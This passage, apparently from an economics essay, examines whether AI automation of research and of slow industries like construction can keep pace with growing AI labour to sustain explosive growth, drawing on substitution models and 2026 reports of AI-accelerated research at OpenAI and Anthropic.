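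Weak competition may partly explain construction's poor productivity growth. In many industries, the most productive producers expand at the expense of the others. In construction, U.S. states with more productive builders have not gained a larger share of the country's building work, and may even have lost some. The problem extends beyond the United States. Between 1996 and 2019, construction productivity fell in 16 of the 29 countries with comparable data. Across all 29, it grew by an average of 0.4 percent a year, compared with 1.6 percent for their economies as a whole. American rules alone can't explain weak growth in so many countries, although other countries also have restrictive planning laws.

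### Whether more research would have helped builders

The construction industry has done little research. Research, software and similar assets make up 4.0 percent of its capital, compared with 7.4 percent in the whole economy, which has about ten times as much of them per worker. According to Yeh, construction patents stagnated after 1970 while manufacturing patents kept increasing. Still, a lack of research seems not to explain the industry's stagnation. Official records show no such assets in construction before 1970, when productivity was rising. The industry then accumulated them faster than the rest of the economy did, while its productivity fell.

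If the regulation argument is right, research was scarce largely because it wasn't profitable. Suppose a new building method would save $5,000 per house and cost $5 million to develop. A company would have to build 1,000 houses to recover the cost, which would take 50 years for a firm that builds 20 a year. If AI cut the development cost to $50,000, ten houses would be enough. Cheaper research could therefore help small firms in particular, since they could justify it without large sales.

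But this works only if most of the $5 million pays for thinking. If it pays for a factory that makes prefabricated walls, AI researchers would save the firm very little, and the factory would still need hundreds of orders a year. A planning board also wouldn't approve a larger project just because building methods had improved. More research would probably have raised construction productivity somewhat, but without larger projects or more competition, many builders would have had little reason to adopt the results.

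The evidence on regulation comes mainly from housing. Chip factories and data centres have rich customers, and their builders can spread the cost of a new method over one large project. Construction's overall record may therefore understate how fast companies could build what AI research needs. But Goolsbee and Syverson's national figures, which include all kinds of construction, look no better than the housing data.

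### Applying the evidence to AI researchers

This evidence, like Charles Jones and Tonetti's account of automation since 1950, comes from a time when people did the research. Human researchers are scarce and specialised. An engineer who has spent 20 years on car engines, for example, can't easily switch to batteries. This helps to explain why more work on energy might have meant less work on other things. Automated research would ease that conflict, because a company could assign new copies of an AI model to batteries, chip-making and building methods on the same day.

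The energy data combine two delays, so they can't show how much this would speed things up. Engineers needed time to invent more efficient engines, furnaces and boilers, and owners needed time to replace the old ones. AI could greatly shorten the first delay, but it wouldn't make old equipment wear out sooner. If replacement accounted for most of the decades-long delay after 1973, much faster research would have made only a modest difference.

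Acemoglu and colleagues' equation is even less suited to predicting the effects of AI. Suppose an industry spends 5 percent of its purchasing budget on AI, and AI's productivity rises while that of its other suppliers stays the same. According to the equation, the industry benefits most if AI becomes nearly 60 percent more productive in five years. If AI improves by more than about 115 percent, the industry is worse off than if AI had not improved at all. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that AI software improves by more than that in a single year. The equation's prediction contradicts the theory behind it, in which a better input always helps. The equation is an approximation that works for modest differences between suppliers, and few past differences were as large as the ones AI might create.

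The condition for directed research should still apply, because it depends on who profits from an invention, not who invents it. AI companies spend heavily on chips and electricity, so they would benefit from research that let them do more with either. OpenAI's work on its own chip, Jalapeño, fits this pattern. A small building firm has much less to gain from better methods and far less money to spend on finding them. Automated research is therefore more likely to address the shortages that slow AI research than the problems of industries that are slow to use its discoveries.

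## How fast the remaining tasks would have to be automated

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below one, any essential task that only people can do eventually limits growth. Charles Jones and Tonetti accept this, and so do Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, who built the model of linked research fields. Both groups therefore think explosive growth can last only if the automated share of tasks approaches 100 percent. They disagree about how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks, and Davidson and colleagues have calculated how quickly it would have to do so for explosive growth to last.

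### The race between AI labour and human tasks

The more AI labour there is, the more the remaining human tasks hold it back. Suppose AI does a share f of the tasks in a field and people do the rest. If AI labour N spreads evenly over its tasks and human labour L over the others, effective labour is

$$\hat L=\left[f\left(\frac{N}{f}\right)^{p}+(1-f)\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{p}\right]^{1/p},\qquad p=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}.$$

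A 1 percent rise in AI labour raises effective labour by s percent, where s is the first term's share of the sum in the brackets. Dividing the first term by the second gives

$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\left(\frac{f}{1-f}\right)^{1/\sigma}\left(\frac{N}{L}\right)^{-(1-\sigma)/\sigma}.$$

More AI labour lowers s, and more automation raises it. The two effects cancel if the ratio of non-automated to automated tasks, (1 − f)/f, falls (1 − σ) times as fast as the ratio of AI to human labour grows. (Davidson and colleagues write θ for σ here.) At σ = 0.5, for example, if AI labour grows by 10 percent a year relative to human labour, (1 − f)/f has to fall by about 5 percent a year.

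The next table starts with AI doing 90 percent of the tasks, again at σ = 0.5.

| AI labour for each unit of human labour | Gain from 1% more AI labour if people keep 10% of tasks | Share of tasks people can keep if the gain is to stay at 0.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.90% | 10% |
| 90 | 0.47% | 3.4% |
| 900 | 0.08% | 1.1% |
| 9,000 | 0.01% | 0.35% |

If people keep 10 percent of the tasks, a 100-fold increase in AI labour raises effective labour from 10 to 92 times the human workforce, and further increases cannot raise it above 100 times. If people's share falls to 1.1 percent during that 100-fold increase, effective labour reaches about 830 times the workforce and can keep growing. The required speed of automation depends heavily on σ. For the same 100-fold increase, people could keep 4.2 percent of the tasks at σ = 0.8, but only 0.44 percent at Charles Jones and Tonetti's preferred value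 of 0.3.

In the model of linked fields, s has the same role that the automated share of tasks had when σ was one. An explosion can therefore continue as long as s stays high enough in enough fields.

In competitive markets, s is also AI's share of a field's total spending on human and AI labour, which makes the condition easier to observe. If AI labour multiplies and its share of spending does not fall, automation is keeping pace with the growth in AI labour.

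### Bursts of growth under partial automation

Growth can be very fast for decades even if automation stops short of 100 percent. In Binder's example, people must keep doing one task in 20. The people AI replaces on other tasks can move to that one until AI labour reaches 19 times human labour. Up to that point, effective labour is the sum of human and AI labour, so it can grow 20-fold.

How much effective labour can then grow depends on σ. If tasks combine only in fixed proportions (σ = 0), the limit is 20-fold. It rises to about 72-fold at σ = 0.3 and 400-fold at σ = 0.5, so Binder's figure is the worst case. Charles Jones and Tonetti's production function gave a much lower limit of 3.6 for the same 5 percent of tasks because that calculation kept the labour on each remaining task constant. A 400-fold rise would take 23 years at 30 percent a year, although growth would slow well before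 the end.

*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* simulates such bursts with Tom Davidson's 2023 model, in which AI takes over more tasks as companies train larger AI systems. The paper adds a limit on the share of tasks that AI can ever do, for instance because the law reserves some jobs for people or customers prefer a human.

| Most tasks AI can ever do | How long double-digit growth lasts | Peak growth of world output (a year) |
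|---|---|---|
| 100% | no end | 85% |
| 99% | 63 years | 81% |
| 95% | 47 years | 71% |
| 90% | 34 years | 60% |
| 80% | 14 years | 44% |
| 60% | 10 years | 23% |
| 40% | 5 years | 12% |
| 20% | never starts | 6% |

The simulated bursts begin between 2037 and 2044, but those dates are based on old assumptions about AI progress, so the bursts' lengths are more informative. Raising the ceiling from 80 to 95 percent makes the burst more than three times as long.

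A second set of simulations has no ceiling on automation but makes some tasks far harder to automate than the rest, as may be true in robotics. If the hardest 10 percent of tasks need a million times more computing for training, full automation comes nine years after double-digit growth begins. If they need a billion times more, the gap is 15 years. By then the economy would have far more money and equipment to automate the last tasks, so a technological ceiling might not last. More money would do less to remove a ceiling set by law or customers' preferences.

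### A model in which automation slows down

The ceiling simulations take the difficulty of each task as given. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) makes it depend on data. In its model, machines get better at a task as the economy does more of it, because the work produces documents, recordings and other material for training AI. The returns to data diminish because a machine's productivity at a task is proportional to the amount of data raised to a power η (eta) below one.

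With a fixed number of machines, the share of tasks that people do eventually shrinks in proportion to

$$t^{-\eta/(1-\eta)},$$

where t is time. At η = 0.2, the value in their illustrations, the share falls with the fourth root of time. If people still did 4 percent of tasks after ten years on such a path, they would do 2 percent after 160 years. In one simulation, automation is quick until machines do about 95 percent of tasks, and then slows to a crawl. (The simulation isn't fitted to any real economy, so it doesn't predict that the slowdown will come at 95 percent.)

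The model easily meets the speed condition, so its modest growth doesn't show that the last tasks will hold growth back. Its machines can do every task to some degree, and people keep a few only because the scarce machines are more useful elsewhere. In the long run, the model's equations imply that a tenfold rise in machine labour cuts people's share of tasks about tenfold, while the condition at σ = 0.5 requires only a threefold cut. Growth stays modest because machine labour grows slowly. When Farboodi and colleagues let the economy build more machines, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Slow automation is therefore compatible with an explosion, as long as it is fast relative to the growth of AI labour.

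This result depends on the assumption that enough data can make machines arbitrarily good at any task. If machines could never do some tasks, the economy would have a long burst of growth instead.

Data from one task can also help machines perform another, and which industries automate first depends partly on where these spillovers occur. If a core of data-rich industries gets most of its useful data from within the core, it can automate quickly while the rest of the economy still relies on people. Software could be in such a core and construction outside it. The three economists also find that, when tasks are complements, markets put too little capital into the tasks with the least data, because firms ignore the value of their data to the rest of the economy.

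### Two ways for AI research to stall

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* applies similar reasoning to AI research with a fixed number of chips and researchers. It separates capability (the share of research tasks AI can do) from efficiency (how much work AI does per chip). In this model, progress can keep accelerating on its own only if both improve fast enough.

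Suppose a company's chips can run AI researchers that do as much work as 1,000 people. If the AIs become more efficient but never learn to plan experiments, human planners will limit progress. If the AIs learn every task but get no more efficient, they can still do only the work of 1,000 people, while new ideas get harder to find.

The capability requirement is a form of the speed condition. People's share of the tasks must shrink more than (1 − σ) times as fast as research effort has had to grow to keep progress steady. To estimate how fast this share shrinks, Tadepalli uses METR's data on the longest tasks AI completes half the time, measured in human working time. Their length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's test, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over 60 percent of the remaining work.

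Better software accounts for a little under half of that progress, and more computing accounts for the rest. With the software part alone, people's share shrinks by about 69 percent a year. At the central value of σ = 0.61, a decline of about 28 percent a year would be enough. With the other central estimates unchanged, capability would pass the test even at σ = 0.

Efficiency meets its requirement by a much smaller margin. The work AI does per chip has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and it needs to grow about 2.4-fold. The estimates behind the first figure range from 9 percent growth a year to more than threefold growth. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs over plausible ranges, both requirements were met in 49 percent of cases, only the capability requirement in 37 percent, only the efficiency requirement in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. The 49 percent reflects the spread of published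 estimates and isn't a forecast.

The result for capability is less secure than it looks, because the calculation judges a task's difficulty only by its length. By that measure, if choosing a research direction takes an hour, AI should already be able to do it. The model also leaves out the chips that experiments need. But an expanding chip industry would help with efficiency, the weaker of the two, because more chips can run more AI researchers even if each chip does no more work.

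### Measurements inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report of November 2026, its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received in October without help, compared with 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The Russian technology site iXBT gives further details in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Success depends heavily on the kind of work:

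| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that serve models | 25% |

AI labour grew even faster. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that the average researcher's agents did 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May.

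These numbers allow a rough test of the speed condition. Between March and October, the ratio of failures to successes fell by a factor of 2.9 on the shorter tasks and 3.6 on the longer ones. For an 11-fold rise in AI labour, the condition requires a fall by a factor of 3.3 if σ is 0.5 and 5.4 if σ is 0.3. Automation at OpenAI therefore seems to have been about fast enough if σ is 0.5, but too slow if it is 0.3.

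The difference between the two periods is only one reason the trial is crude. The success rate covers only tasks that researchers choose to hand over, so it doesn't measure the share of all research that AI can do, and OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. Agents' hours are also a poor measure of their work. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median answer was that a team would give up 40 percent of its people to keep its best coding agents for three months. Taken literally, agents add about two thirds of a person's work for each researcher, far less than 5.7 workdays a day would imply. If so, the human tasks may not be a bottleneck yet, because people could still do everything that agents can't, provided that agents can do at least 40 percent of the work.

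The remaining tasks include some of the most important ones. OpenAI's researchers credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind its two latest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The exceptions included ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra that researchers working on the first stage of training developed in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One of these researchers still had better judgement than the agents about which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all confident that this would last.

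After spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times, and other ways of analysing the benchmark scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

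This is good evidence that AI already speeds up AI research, but outsiders can't check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The evidence also doesn't show whether the acceleration will continue. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

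At OpenAI, the acceleration is harder to see. Its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Epoch AI estimates that progress since late 2024 has been only slightly slower, at 14 points a year. Most of the growth in agents' work came in the last few months of that period, so the average may hide a recent acceleration.

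Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If that were true, a mere doubling of progress would point to severe bottlenecks elsewhere, such as computing power for experiments. But METR considers the polls very weak evidence.

Another of Anthropic's figures gives evidence about σ within research. The company's staff added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR calculates that code output could at most double if research needed code and other work in fixed proportions. METR (2026) adds in a July note that if σ between code and other work were below about 0.5, coding would have to be at least 23 times faster to explain an eightfold increase. This suggests that either coding has sped up by that much or σ is above about 0.5, and a σ that high would make the speed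 condition easier to meet. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as valuable as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the calculation.

### Robots and the slow industries

These measurements all concern research done on computers, so they are weak evidence of how fast AI will take over work in laboratories, chip factories and power stations, or on building sites. That work matters even if AI research meets the speed condition. With the weights Davidson and colleagues use, fully automating software research brings growth only to the threshold of an explosion. If all other fields automated too slowly, AI's share of their labour costs would shrink towards zero and the economy would stay at the threshold. Even a small but lasting AI share of labour costs in hardware research would push the economy past it.

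Robots have improved, partly because the methods behind language models also work for movement. Binder wrote in August 2026 that language models could control robot arms and fly drones, and that robots trained on recordings of people operating machines remotely could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. These skills are useful, but maintaining a power station is much harder.

The price of robots is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. A $30,000 robot that worked 24 hours a day in place of people earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. If robots could do most jobs on a building site, construction firms would have a strong reason to buy them.

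If robot labour doubled every year relative to human labour, the ratio of non-automated to automated tasks would have to fall by 29 percent a year to meet the speed condition at σ = 0.5. Charles Jones and Tonetti estimate that this ratio fell by about 3 percent a year in American business between 1950 and 2023. Machine labour grew much more slowly in that period, so this pace of automation was roughly enough to keep up.

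Binder argues that the time industries take to adopt AI would delay an industrial explosion by a few years at most, which is little compared with the uncertainty about when the necessary AI will arrive. That is reasonable if every industry lags by about the same amount. But if construction took 15 years longer to adopt AI than machine-building, the economy could spend much of that time with more machines than its buildings could hold.

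### Data that would show whether automation is keeping pace

The most useful figure would be AI's share of spending on research labour, together with the amount of work AI does. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used just over $600 worth of agents a day in mid-August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). That rose to $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Salaries can't have quadrupled in two months, so AI's share of spending has almost certainly risen.

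A rising share is normal for a new technology, though. Computers' share of business income rose in the late 1990s before it fell. If agents' work grows another 100-fold and their share of labour spending holds steady or rises, AI research will probably have met the condition. If the share falls, human tasks are becoming the bottleneck. Researchers would also notice themselves spending more and more of their time on the few things agents can't do, a possibility OpenAI raised in September.

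Spending can mislead when chips are scarce, because a shortage raises the price of AI labour and therefore its share of spending, even if AI takes over no new tasks. A direct count of tasks would help. Anthropic has divided its model research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it has published only the totals. If it released the full list every year, outsiders could see whether the hardest categories were shrinking or whether agents were only getting better at work they already did. Tadepalli's results suggest that a second priority is to measure how quickly AI companies reduce the computing their models need for a given task. That rate accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether both requirements hold.

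Slow industries will be harder to track. Detailed input-output tables take years to appear, so official data could miss much of a period of rapid change. Data on construction firms' spending on robots and wages would be available sooner. If robots' share of that spending kept rising as their numbers multiplied, construction would be automating fast enough. If robots became common on building sites but their share of spending fell, most of the money would be going to workers whose jobs robots still couldn't do, and adding more robots would do little to speed up the construction of chip factories and power stations.
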